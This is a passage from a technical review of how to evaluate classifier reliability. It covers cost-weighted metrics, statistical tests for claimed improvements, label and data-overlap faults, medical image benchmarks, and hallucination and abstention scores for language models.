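| Ionosphere | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The prior-weighted metric was best on all five datasets, but the test favoured it because the team drew the costs of the decisions from the same Beta distribution used to weight the metric. It remained among the best when they drew the costs from distributions peaking at 0.2, 0.5 or even 0.9. The metric for picking the most promising cases was best on only three of the five datasets, and on the ionosphere data its ranking differed slightly from the actual results.

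Three case studies used costs from outside the team's set-up. The metric for yes-or-no decisions was the best guide to the cost of approving credit, and the metric for picking cases was second best for choosing loans within a fixed budget. For a wind farm deciding how much electricity to sell in advance, the prior-weighted metrics had the highest median agreement with profit, but it was only 0.16, and the middle 90% of results included negative values.

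With more than two classes, the prior-weighted metric did about as well as the Brier score. Most image classifiers have many classes, so the Brier score may be good enough for comparing them in general. Explicit weights are more useful for a two-way decision where one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as whether to biopsy.

### Adding robustness to the calculation

A cost-weighted score covers accuracy and uncertainty but not robustness, unless the test data include shifted images. Costs do have the advantage of using the same unit on every test set, so a clinic can weight each set by how often it expects such images. Suppose a missed melanoma costs nine times as much as a needless biopsy, and two models make these errors per 1,000 photographs:

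| Model and camera | Missed melanomas | Needless biopsies | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, old camera | 5 | 60 | 105 |
| A, new camera | 20 | 120 | 300 |
| B, old camera | 8 | 63 | 135 |
| B, new camera | 11 | 81 | 180 |

If a share $s$ of the photographs comes from the new camera, A costs $105 + 195s$ and B costs $135 + 45s$. A costs less when $s$ is below 20%, and B costs less when it is above. The clinic can therefore estimate the weight on robustness by counting photographs. Attacks are harder to include, because their frequency depends on what an attacker stands to gain.

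### A single number or a profile

A developer who trains hundreds of versions of a network needs a rule for choosing one, and a computer can apply that rule if each version has a single score. The study by Hesse and colleagues contains nearly 3,000 measurements, which few people could compare without a summary. A score fixed in advance also stops developers from advertising whichever measure makes their model look best.

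A profile reports each quality separately, so it keeps information that an average loses. WideResNet-70-16's average DAR of 53%, for example, hides results ranging from 80% on clean images to 6% on unrecognisable ones. From the separate results, a clinic can apply its own weights, or set minimum requirements before it compares anything else. If it required a calibration error below 0.005, it would rule out both Hiera networks in QUBA's top five. It could then choose EVA02-B/14 for its accuracy, or ConvNeXtV2-B if attacks were a concern. But many users don't know how serious different errors would be well enough to choose weights, and a long table of results may leave them relying on accuracy out of habit.

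Researchers can publish the profile with a score and its weights. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting scores for at least two kinds of decision alongside the usual metrics. They also warn that a developer could choose weights to favour a particular model, and they fixed their own weights before running the experiments. Repeating the ranking with other plausible weights shows whether the winner depends on them. For networks A and B, the winner changed once accuracy counted 1.29 times as much as each of the other qualities.

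## How can you tell whether a reported improvement is real?

A reported improvement is real if the new method caused it and it would appear again with other test images and newly trained networks. A higher score can also come from a better starting network, more tuning, a lucky training run or faults in the test data. The order of the work matters because several of these problems are hard to correct once researchers have seen the test results.

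### A protocol

1. State the claim and choose a primary metric for each part of it. "More reliable" is too vague to test, but "lower NLL on blurred images, with no loss of clean accuracy" can turn out to be false.
2. Give the old and new methods the same architecture, training data, pretraining and computing budget. A method that trains five networks should compete with an ensemble of five ordinary ones.
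3. Tune every method on validation data with a similar number of attempts, and keep the test shifts out of the tuning.
4. Recalibrate every method in the same way, for example by temperature scaling, and report the results before and after.
5. Train each method several times from different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training images.
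6. Compare the methods on the same test images, and test the differences.
7. Report the result for each shift as well as the average. If ECE falls by 0.08 under heavy noise but rises by 0.02 under each of three kinds of blur, the average improves while a clinic with blurred photographs is worse off.

To claim that one classifier is better overall, researchers must show either that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one (Pareto dominance), or that it has a better combined score using weights fixed in advance. Scores vary a little by chance, so a claim of "no loss" also needs a margin. For example, researchers could decide beforehand to accept a loss of up to 0.3 percentage points of clean accuracy, then check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies above −0.3.

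### Did the new method cause the gain?

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compares a simple classifier, also called VOLTA, with ten established ways of estimating uncertainty. The classifier matches an image's features against one learned prototype per class, trains with the ordinary classification loss, and then applies temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 its ECE was 0.010, while the other methods in the main table ranged from 0.0185 to 0.0935.

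The comparison breaks two of the rules above. VOLTA's features came from an 18-layer network pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet images, but the rival methods for images used a small convolutional network trained only on the CIFAR images. Temperature scaling was also one of the ten rivals instead of a correction applied to all of them. The lower ECE could therefore come from pretraining, from temperature scaling or from VOLTA's own design. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to give every method the same pretrained features and fit a temperature for each.

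Horowitz and Gal (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. Their method, NeSCal, adds a penalty during training when examples with similar features get different class probabilities. They compared it with ordinary training and six other training methods on 11 combinations of dataset and network. For each combination, all methods used the same architecture, data and training schedule. They chose each method's settings by negative log-likelihood (NLL) on validation data, then fitted a temperature for every trained network.

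These are the NLLs on the CIFAR datasets, where WideResNet is a residual network with wider layers:

| Setting | Ordinary → NeSCal, before scaling | Reduction | Ordinary → NeSCal, after scaling | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.2065 → 0.1843 | 10.8% | 0.1863 → 0.1698 | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.1972 → 0.1752 | 11.2% | 0.1575 → 0.1566 | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.8782 → 0.8026 | 8.6% | 0.8489 → 0.7944 | 6.4% |
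| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.8785 → 0.7760 | 11.7% | 0.8070 → 0.7613 | 5.7% |

The first two rows look almost the same before temperature scaling. Afterwards, the gain in the first row mostly remains, but the gain in the second nearly disappears. A developer with a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 could get almost all of NeSCal's benefit by fitting a single number, the temperature, to an ordinary network.

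Tuning was less even. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, Horowitz and Gal searched 30 combinations of settings for NeSCal, at most four for focal loss and at most two for label smoothing, so NeSCal had more chances to find a good setting. They also chose the settings using two of the four seeds in the final results. A training run that was lucky on the validation images may also do well on the test images, so reusing those seeds can favour the method with the most attempts. Results from the other two seeds alone would avoid this.

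### Testing the difference on the same images

Suppose an old network gets 80.0% of 10,000 test images right and a new one gets 80.5%. The standard error of an accuracy is the typical size of the chance error that comes from using a limited number of images. For one network it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{10{,}000}} = 0.004,$$

or 0.40 percentage points. If each network had its own random sample of images, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 0.57 points. The half-point gain is smaller than that, so it could easily be chance.

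Researchers usually test both networks on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. An image that both networks get right, or both get wrong, has no effect on the difference. Suppose 300 images change from wrong to right and 250 change from right to wrong. McNemar's test divides the net change by the square root of the total number of changes:

$$z = \frac{300-250}{\sqrt{300+250}} = \frac{50}{23.5} = 2.1$$

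If a change in either direction were equally likely, a value beyond ±1.96 would occur about 5% of the time. The gain has a p-value of 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The same half-point gain is weaker evidence when the two networks disagree on more images. If the new network corrected 1,050 of the old one's errors but made 1,000 new ones, $z$ would be $50/\sqrt{2050}$, or about 1.1. Readers can't tell from the two accuracies alone how many images changed in each direction, so a paper should report both counts.

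The images in a corrupted test set are not independent of each other. CIFAR-10-C, for example, contains 75 corrupted versions of each of 10,000 images, and an oddly shaped boat may be hard to classify in all 75. Treating them as 750,000 independent images would make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √75, or nearly nine. The analysis should treat all versions of an image as one group.

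### Training the networks again

McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks, so it doesn't show whether the new method would do better again with other random starting weights. Random variation between training runs can be larger than the gains that papers report. When Horowitz and Gal trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way, the accuracies over four seeds had a standard deviation of 0.82 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about a point.

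Here are invented accuracies for two methods, each trained with the same five seeds:

| Seed | Old method | New method | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79.6% | 80.4% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 80.1% | −0.3 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 80.9% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 79.7% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 80.3% | 80.6% | 0.3 |

Running only the first seed would show a gain of 0.8 points, while running only the second would show a loss. The average gain is 0.4 points and the standard deviation of the gains is 0.48, so the standard error is $0.48/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.21. The $t$ statistic is 0.4/0.21, or 1.9, which is below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level with five pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.2 to 1.0 points. If the average and the spread stayed the same, nine seeds would be enough for significance.

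Few papers train that many networks. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) used three seeds for its image classifiers and compared methods with z-tests, which treat the variation between runs as exactly known. With three runs per method, a z-test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 12% of the time, even if the scores follow a bell curve. A t-test allows for the uncertainty in the estimated variation. On ImageNet, a new seed changed which half of the validation images was used to fit the correction and which half to test it, but the pretrained network stayed the same. The ImageNet intervals therefore can't show how much the results would vary if someone trained the network again.

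Counting wins can also make a result look more consistent than it is. After temperature scaling, NeSCal had the lowest NLL in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. This table divides each lead over the best rival by its standard error, which follows from the reported variation over four seeds:

| Setting | Lead in NLL | Lead divided by standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jannis (tabular) | 0.0062 | 8 |
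| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.0508 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.0115 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.0068 | 0.7 |
| Covertype (tabular) | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.0002 | below 0.1 |
| Helena (tabular) | 0.0001 | below 0.1 |

Three of the leads are clear, and four are too small to tell apart from ties. Horowitz and Gal also ran a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences across settings by size. Where NeSCal beat a rival in all eight settings, the p-value was 0.008, the smallest possible with eight settings. But the test assumes the settings are independent, and four of them combine the same two networks with the same two datasets. Horowitz and Gal acknowledge this and call these p-values exploratory.

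### Bootstrapping ECE and AUGRC

McNemar's test works because accuracy is a sum over images. ECE and AUGRC are not, so neither has such a simple test. Bootstrapping can be used for both, because it simulates collecting new test sets. Each repetition draws $n$ images at random from the test set of $n$ images, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the metric for both networks on the drawn images and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between the networks.

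Five invented images are enough to show the calculation:

| Image | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.95, right | 0.90, right |
| b | 0.90, wrong | 0.85, right |
| c | 0.80, right | 0.75, right |
| d | 0.70, right | 0.65, wrong |
| e | 0.60, wrong | 0.55, wrong |

With one ECE bin for confidences below 0.75 and another for the rest, the original images and two possible draws give these results:

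| Images drawn | AUGRC, A | AUGRC, B | ECE, A | ECE, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c, d, e (original) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| a, b, b, d, e | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| a, c, c, d, e | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

In the first draw, image b appears twice and c is missing. A's confident mistake counts twice, so B has the better ECE as well as the better AUGRC. In the second draw, b is missing and A is better on both. Five images are too few to tell which network is better. The same procedure with 10,000 images gives a much narrower interval, and using the same draw for both networks keeps the advantage of a paired comparison.

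Sampling noise inflates ECE, and resampling the images for a bootstrap adds more noise. For a perfectly calibrated network, the gap in each bin is about √2 times as large in a bootstrap sample as in the original test set. Subtracting one network's ECE from the other's cancels part of this inflation, but less of it if one network is much better calibrated. The Brier score and NLL avoid the problem because each is an average of separate scores for each image, so they are better primary metrics. Researchers can then use ECE to explain where a gain came from.

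Bootstrapping the test images doesn't account for variation between training runs. To include it, researchers can resample the runs too, then resample the images and average the metric over the chosen runs. This works poorly with only three runs, because resampling so few underestimates the variation between them by about 18%. Researchers who fitted a temperature on a small validation set can also resample that set and refit the temperature each time.

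### When a test finds no difference

Ray and Srivastava tested four auxiliary losses, which are extra training goals such as keeping the class prototypes far apart. They removed one loss at a time, using three seeds on CIFAR-10. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points and ECE by at most 0.002, and none of the changes was significant.

With three seeds, this test could easily miss a useful effect. If ECE varies between runs by 0.003, as in the paper's main table, a change must exceed about 0.007 to be significant, which is more than a quarter of the full model's ECE of 0.0244 in this experiment. Removing the losses one at a time also can't show the effect of removing all four, since each might make up for the absence of another.

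The paper also describes the full model in two incompatible ways. One passage defines it as the simplified version, which has no auxiliary losses, while another lists them among its parts. If the first is correct, the experiment that removed these losses compared the model with itself. The ECE of 0.0244 is also far from the 0.010 in the main table, and close to the 0.0268 for an ordinary network with temperature scaling. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a small classifier on pretrained features can be well calibrated on CIFAR-10 without elaborate additions.

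To show that a component is unnecessary, researchers should first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.003 in ECE. They then need enough runs that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.003 and 0.003.

### When the metrics disagree

TrustMix adjusts a network after training. It uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. As the distance grows, TrustMix moves the network's logits towards a fixed fallback based on the average logits on the training data. Ziomek and colleagues fit the rate of this change on clean validation images only, which keeps the test shifts out of the tuning.

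They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with two networks for each. In every case, TrustMix had the lowest ECE on corrupted images or was statistically tied with the lowest, but its NLL was less consistent. These are some of the results:

| Correction | CIFAR-100 WideResNet, corrupted: ECE / NLL | ImageNet ViT, clean: ECE / NLL | ImageNet ViT, corrupted: ECE / NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
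| None | 0.288 / 3.61 | 0.058 / 0.84 | 0.028 / 3.25 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.225 / 3.36 | 0.034 / 0.79 | 0.101 / 3.27 |
| TrustMix | 0.192 / 3.45 | 0.018 / 0.74 | 0.021 / 3.28 |

On CIFAR-100, the ECEs of TrustMix and temperature scaling are statistically tied, but this means little with only three seeds. The ImageNet results are more informative. Temperature scaling more than tripled the vision transformer's ECE on corrupted images, much as Hekler and colleagues found for EVA. TrustMix avoided this increase and had a lower ECE on clean images than both temperature scaling and the uncorrected network. On corrupted images, it only tied with the uncorrected network.

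ECE can improve when NLL does not, because ECE uses only the top class's probability, and the true class is often not the top one when images are heavily corrupted. If a model mistakes a melanoma for a naevus, lowering its confidence in "naevus" from 90% to 60% reduces the overconfidence, but it improves NLL only if melanoma gets some of those 30 percentage points. The results therefore support a claim only about confidence in the top class. They also cover only the highest of the five corruption levels, so a clinic with slightly blurred photographs would need results at the lower levels too.

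With enough comparisons, at least one will usually show an improvement by chance. Five metrics on each of four shifts make 20 comparisons. If a method had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Ray and Srivastava planned to compare VOLTA with ten other methods on five metrics, which makes 50 tests. If there were no real differences, an average of 2.5 of those tests would be false positives at that threshold.

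Naming a primary metric in advance avoids most of this problem. Researchers who want to test all 20 comparisons can use Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The p-value of 0.03 from the McNemar example would fail even if it were the smallest of the 20, because it is above 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

Using the test data to choose the best version has a similar effect. In one additional analysis, Horowitz and Gal tried five corrections on each trained network and reported whichever gave the best test result. They disclose this, but a user who had to choose a correction before seeing the test results would probably do slightly worse.

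### Faults in the test data

A statistical test can confirm that two networks score differently, but it doesn't show that the higher-scoring network is more accurate, because some of the test labels may be wrong. Suppose experts find that 40 of the 300 images that changed from wrong to right are mislabeled, and that the old network's answers were correct. Those 40 apparent gains are actually losses. The new network then has 260 real gains and 290 real losses, so it is 0.3 points less accurate than the old one.

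For this comparison, experts need to recheck only those of the 10,000 images on which the two networks give different answers, because a wrong label on any other image doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. The experts shouldn't know which network gave which answer. Rechecking only the new network's mistakes would be unfair, because corrections could raise its measured accuracy but never lower it.

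Wrong labels also distort measures of confidence. Suppose 3% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, and a network always gives the truly correct class a probability of 99.9%. Its NLL is 0.21. If it gave that class 97% instead, its NLL would fall to 0.13, although all its answers were correct in both cases. A method that only lowers confidence can therefore appear to improve the probabilities. When an image has no single correct label, it is better to compare the network's probabilities with the spread of several experts' opinions.

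Overlap between pretraining data and test data is another source of false gains. Suppose a network is 80% accurate on new images but 98% accurate on images it was trained on. If 5% of the test images were in its pretraining data, its measured accuracy would be 80.9%, nearly a percentage point too high. Researchers can search the pretraining data for copies and near-copies, remove the matching test images and recalculate the results. If they can't inspect the pretraining data, they should compare methods that start from the same pretrained network, so that any overlap is the same for each method.

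Removing copies of test images from the training data doesn't make that kind of image unfamiliar. Networks trained on web images, for example, will still have been trained on blurry images like those in ImageNet-C. Similarly, the classes in an out-of-distribution (OOD) detection test may be missing from the classifier's list but common in its pretraining data, so a good result is weak evidence that the detector would recognise a truly new condition.

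Tuning a detector on the same unknown classes used to test it inflates its score, as with Lee and Kang's fitted detectors and the thresholds in DS-F1. Developers can tune detectors on OpenOOD's validation classes and robustness methods on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions.

### What evaluation software standardises

Shared software removes accidental differences, such as two teams calculating ECE with different bins. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a library with common training and testing routines, 26 metrics and 27 ready-made datasets. It includes corrupted images that the team generated and published so that everyone can test on the same files, and it uses OpenOOD's split between validation and test data. Uncertainty Baselines implements many uncertainty methods in the TensorFlow framework. Lafage and colleagues say that it has fewer methods than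 their library and that these are harder to combine because they aren't integrated.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) argue in *probly* that the field still has no standard evaluation protocol. Their package divides the work into four stages: adapting a model, representing its uncertainty, turning that into a score or decision, and evaluating the result on a task. In their benchmark of a 50-layer network on ImageNet, with three runs per method, an ordinary single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting inputs from unknown classes far from the training data. A paper that omitted the ordinary network, or tested on only one of these tasks, could mislead readers about what a new method adds.

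These packages leave the most important choices to the user, who still has to state the claim, choose the primary metric, match the pretraining and tuning effort, decide how many seeds to run, and check the labels and the overlap. Convenient features can also cause mistakes. Torch-Uncertainty can save the best version of a network for each validation metric, and Lafage and colleagues show that these versions can come from different points in training. A paper that took its accuracy from one version and its ECE from another would present results from two different networks as if they came from one.

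## Do these measures and findings hold in medicine and for language models?

The measures in the earlier sections apply directly to medical classifiers and to language models that pick from a fixed list of labels. A language model that writes its own answer gives no probability for each class, so researchers need other ways to get a confidence score and decide whether the answer is right. In both fields, tests so far support the earlier finding that improving one quality does not reliably improve the others.

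### What is different about medicine

Many medical tasks have only a few classes, so researchers can check the calibration of each one. But the classes are often very uneven in size, which makes accuracy easy to misread. If 19% of patients need a specialist, a program that never refers anyone is 81% accurate. A missed disease also usually does more harm than a false alarm. When a classifier is used at a new hospital, the equipment, the patients and the mix of diseases can all change at once.

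Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, built an early test around these problems, called RETINA. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness, and experts grade photographs of the retina from 0 (healthy) to 4 (the most advanced form). The classifier has to decide whether an eye has at least moderate disease, the point at which international guidelines call for a specialist. About 19% of the eyes in the main test set do. The benchmark has two kinds of shift:

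| Shift | Training images | Familiar test images | Shifted test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 35,126 from the EyePACS collection | 42,670 from EyePACS | 2,929 from India, taken with other equipment |
| Severity | 33,545, none worse than moderate | 40,727, none worse than moderate | 3,524, all severe or worse |

All the shifted images in the severity test show eyes that need a specialist, so accuracy on them is the share of sick eyes that the classifier catches. A program that referred everyone would score 100%, so the result means little without the number of healthy eyes that the classifier flags. Band and colleagues expect a good classifier to get most of these severe cases right but to be less certain about them, since some show signs that milder disease does not, such as bleeding inside the eye.

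Their main test is selective prediction at every referral rate, on familiar images, shifted images and a mixture of the two. On the mixture, a classifier scores better if its uncertainty rises on shifted images, because it then refers those first.

When classes are uneven, a classifier can have high accuracy on the remaining images and still miss disease. Suppose it keeps 700 of 1,000 eyes and calls them all healthy, but 10 are diseased. It is 98.6% accurate on the eyes it kept, yet it missed every diseased eye among them. A clinic needs the number of missed cases as well as the overall error rate.

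### A better ranking with more missed cases

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, found this problem in a comparison of a single network with an ensemble. They used 917 images of single cells from cervical smears, 675 of them abnormal. They trained two small transformers, fitted a temperature for each on separate images, and averaged their probabilities. These are the results for the better transformer, Swin-Tiny, and for the ensemble, over five rounds of cross-validation:

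| Measure | Swin-Tiny | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells flagged as abnormal | 21 | 11 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The ensemble halved AURC, with a lower value in all five rounds, but its calibration was worse in four of them. The worse calibration fits the earlier explanation that averaging well-calibrated members tends to leave an ensemble underconfident.

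When Albzour and Lam pooled all the test predictions, the ensemble made no errors in its most confident 73%, while Swin-Tiny made its first error after 18%. This difference depends heavily on one very confident mistake by Swin-Tiny. The network made 31 errors, but by the weighting formula for AURC, this one alone accounts for about a quarter of its pooled AURC. Comparing the models by AUGRC would show how much of the ensemble's advantage remains when no single error counts for so much.

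Which system is better also depends on how common the disease is. On these images, the ensemble misses four more abnormal cells than Swin-Tiny and raises ten fewer false alarms, so Swin-Tiny is the better choice if a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But abnormal cells make up 74% of this collection and are rare in real screening. If 5% of 10,000 images were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, the ensemble would miss about 3 more abnormal images and raise about 390 fewer false alarms. Swin-Tiny would then be the better choice only if a missed abnormality were more than about 130 times as bad as a false alarm. This estimate is rough because chance could easily explain a difference of four missed cells.

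### Does good calibration carry over to another hospital?

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the calibration method that works best for vision-language models at one hospital stays best elsewhere. The benchmark has over 1,638 experiments on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, and covers four general-purpose CLIP models and four medical models. The team adapted most of them with 16 labelled examples per class, adjusting only a small set of numbers that serve as the prompt.

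These are some of the results without any added calibration method:

| Model and images | Accuracy, familiar → shifted | ECE, familiar → shifted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 69.2% → 32.9% | 0.044 → 0.337 |
| PLIP, tissue | 85.4% → 52.8% | 0.070 → 0.186 |
| BioMedCLIP, chest X-ray | 73.6% → 74.6% | 0.078 → 0.090 |
| MedCLIP, chest X-ray | 65.8% → 79.2% | 0.240 → 0.290 |

MedCLIP's calibration got worse although its accuracy rose by 13 points. At 79.2% accuracy, at least part of an ECE of 0.290 must come from underconfidence, because overconfidence alone would require an average confidence of 108%.

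One version of CLIP, tuned with a method that draws on what the model had learned before tuning, showed the opposite pattern on retinal photographs. Its ECE fell from 0.283 to 0.188 under shift, while its accuracy dropped from 72% to 28%. The earlier warning that a lower ECE can be a coincidence therefore applies to these models too.

Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the calibration methods by ECE on familiar images and again on shifted ones, for 30 combinations of model and shifted dataset. Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings averaged −0.06. It was negative in 17 cases and positive in 13, and none of the positive values was significant. Each ranking covers at most seven methods, so a single coefficient is very noisy, but an average this close to zero over 30 cases is good evidence that the ranking on familiar images does not predict the ranking on shifted ones. A hospital that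 wants the best-calibrated option therefore has to test the candidates on its own images.

Medical pretraining usually improved calibration, but MedCLIP was the worst calibrated model on X-rays. Sharifdeen and colleagues suggest that BioMedCLIP did better because it learned from a much broader collection of biomedical images and text. Training data closer to the task didn't always mean better calibration. On familiar retinal photographs, PLIP and QuiltNet, which specialise in tissue slides, had slightly lower ECEs than the other models.

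As on ImageNet, more accurate models were not consistently better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and ECE changed sign depending on the calibration method and the model. Some of the X-ray correlations were exactly 1 or −1, but these are uninformative because they were computed from only two points, which always lie on a line.

The team also proposed its own method, which trains the model to separate the true class from the others by a larger and more even margin. It had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on familiar images but in only 4 of 12 under shift. Some of the gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. For MedCLIP on retinal photographs, ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.049, but the ordinary version varied by 0.025 between seeds, and with three seeds a drop of that size could be due to chance.

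### Language models that pick from a list

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a prompt lists four diagnoses as A to D, researchers can take the probabilities of those letters and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose the letters get 40%, 20%, 15% and 5%, with the remaining 20% on other tokens. Rescaling gives 50%, 25%, 19% and 6%, and the highest, 50%, is the confidence. Researchers can then compute accuracy, the Brier score, NLL, ECE, failure AUROC and AUGRC as they do for images.

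HELM, the *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), was an early attempt to evaluate several of these qualities together. Corso and colleagues note that it covered many of the same metrics as their study of image classifiers.

Prompt wording is a new source of variation. Rewording a question without changing its meaning is like blurring a photograph, because the correct answer stays the same. Sharifdeen and colleagues tried seven prompt templates on retinal photographs. Calibration was most stable with the plain phrase "a photo of a" and varied widely with a deliberately noisy template.

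Averaging a model's accuracy over several wordings of the same questions can hide how often its answers change. If a model is 80% accurate with each of five wordings, the share of questions it gets right with all five can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the errors always fall on the same questions, and 0 if each wording fails on a different fifth of them. The average shows the accuracy a typical user gets, while the share right under every wording is a worst-case measure, like robust accuracy.

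### Language models that write their own answers

When a model answers in its own words, a judge has to decide whether "a harmless mole" counts as "naevus". Benchmarks often use a program or another language model as the judge, and its mistakes become part of the score. If the judge accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 64% and one that is right 80% of the time scores 82%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 18.

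The judging procedure can also favour leniency. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first checks answers with scripts and keyword matching. A language model then reviews only the responses that the scripts marked wrong, so it can correct mistaken rejections but not mistaken acceptances.

Confidence is harder to define as well, because the model may spread its probability over many phrasings of the same answer. Researchers use three substitutes:

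| Source of confidence | How it works | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Multiplying them penalises long answers, and some companies don't reveal them |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | The request can change the answer |
| Repeated samples | Ask several times and measure how often the commonest answer appears | It costs several times as much, and a model can repeat the same mistake |

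For example, if each token has a probability of 95%, the product is 95% for a one-token answer and 36% for a 20-token one. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this penalty on longer answers. Any of the three scores can rank answers for failure AUROC or AUGRC, but ECE and the Brier score require one that is meant to be a probability.

### Guessing instead of declining

A language model can say that it doesn't know, so each question has three main outcomes: right, wrong or declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions with open answers. Its "hallucination rate" is

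$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly answered} + \text{declined}},$$

the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

The company's results from October and November 2026 gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. How many wrong answers a user would get also depends on how many answers the model knows. At a rate of 59%, a model that knew 70% of the answers would be wrong on 18% of all questions, and one that knew 50% would be wrong on 30%.

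A model with a higher rate can even make fewer mistakes. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 14% | 56% | 20% |

Model B's hallucination rate is a third of Model A's, but B gives more than twice as many wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero even though it would be useless.

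Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If $a$ is accuracy and $N$ is the net score as a fraction, then $N = a - h(1-a)$, so accuracy follows from the other two numbers:

$$a = \frac{N+h}{1+h}$$

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48, which gives these approximate results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
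| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Opus answered more questions correctly than Gemini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The additional correct answers may be worth the extra errors for a user who checks every answer, but one who can't check would probably prefer Gemini.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a more extreme case in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 40 models tested, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered about 41% of all questions incorrectly. The two measures can also improve separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. Much of that improvement must have come from declining questions that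 the older model would have got wrong.

The choice of questions affects some measures more than others. Version 1.1 dropped questions that most models could already answer, and Artificial Analysis warns that most net scores fell as a result. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. Removing 200 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25, but leaves its hallucination rate at 50%.

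The net score also gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may suit a quiz, but it is too low for drug doses.

### When some errors cost more than others

UtilityBench has 15,000 questions. Half are answerable. For the other half, the model should decline or ask for clarification because something in the question is missing or false. The model earns 1 point for a right answer or a justified refusal. It loses $L$ points for a wrong answer, where $L$ is set separately for each question, and $C$ points for refusing an answerable question. The standard setting is $C = 2$.

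If a question is answerable and the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average and refusing earns $-C$. The model should therefore answer when

$$p \ge \frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

With $C = 2$, the threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses 5 points, 86% when it loses 20 and 97% when it loses 100. A model should be more cautious if the question may be unanswerable, because refusing could then earn a point. If the chance of this is 30% and a wrong answer loses 5 points, the threshold rises from 50% to 65%.

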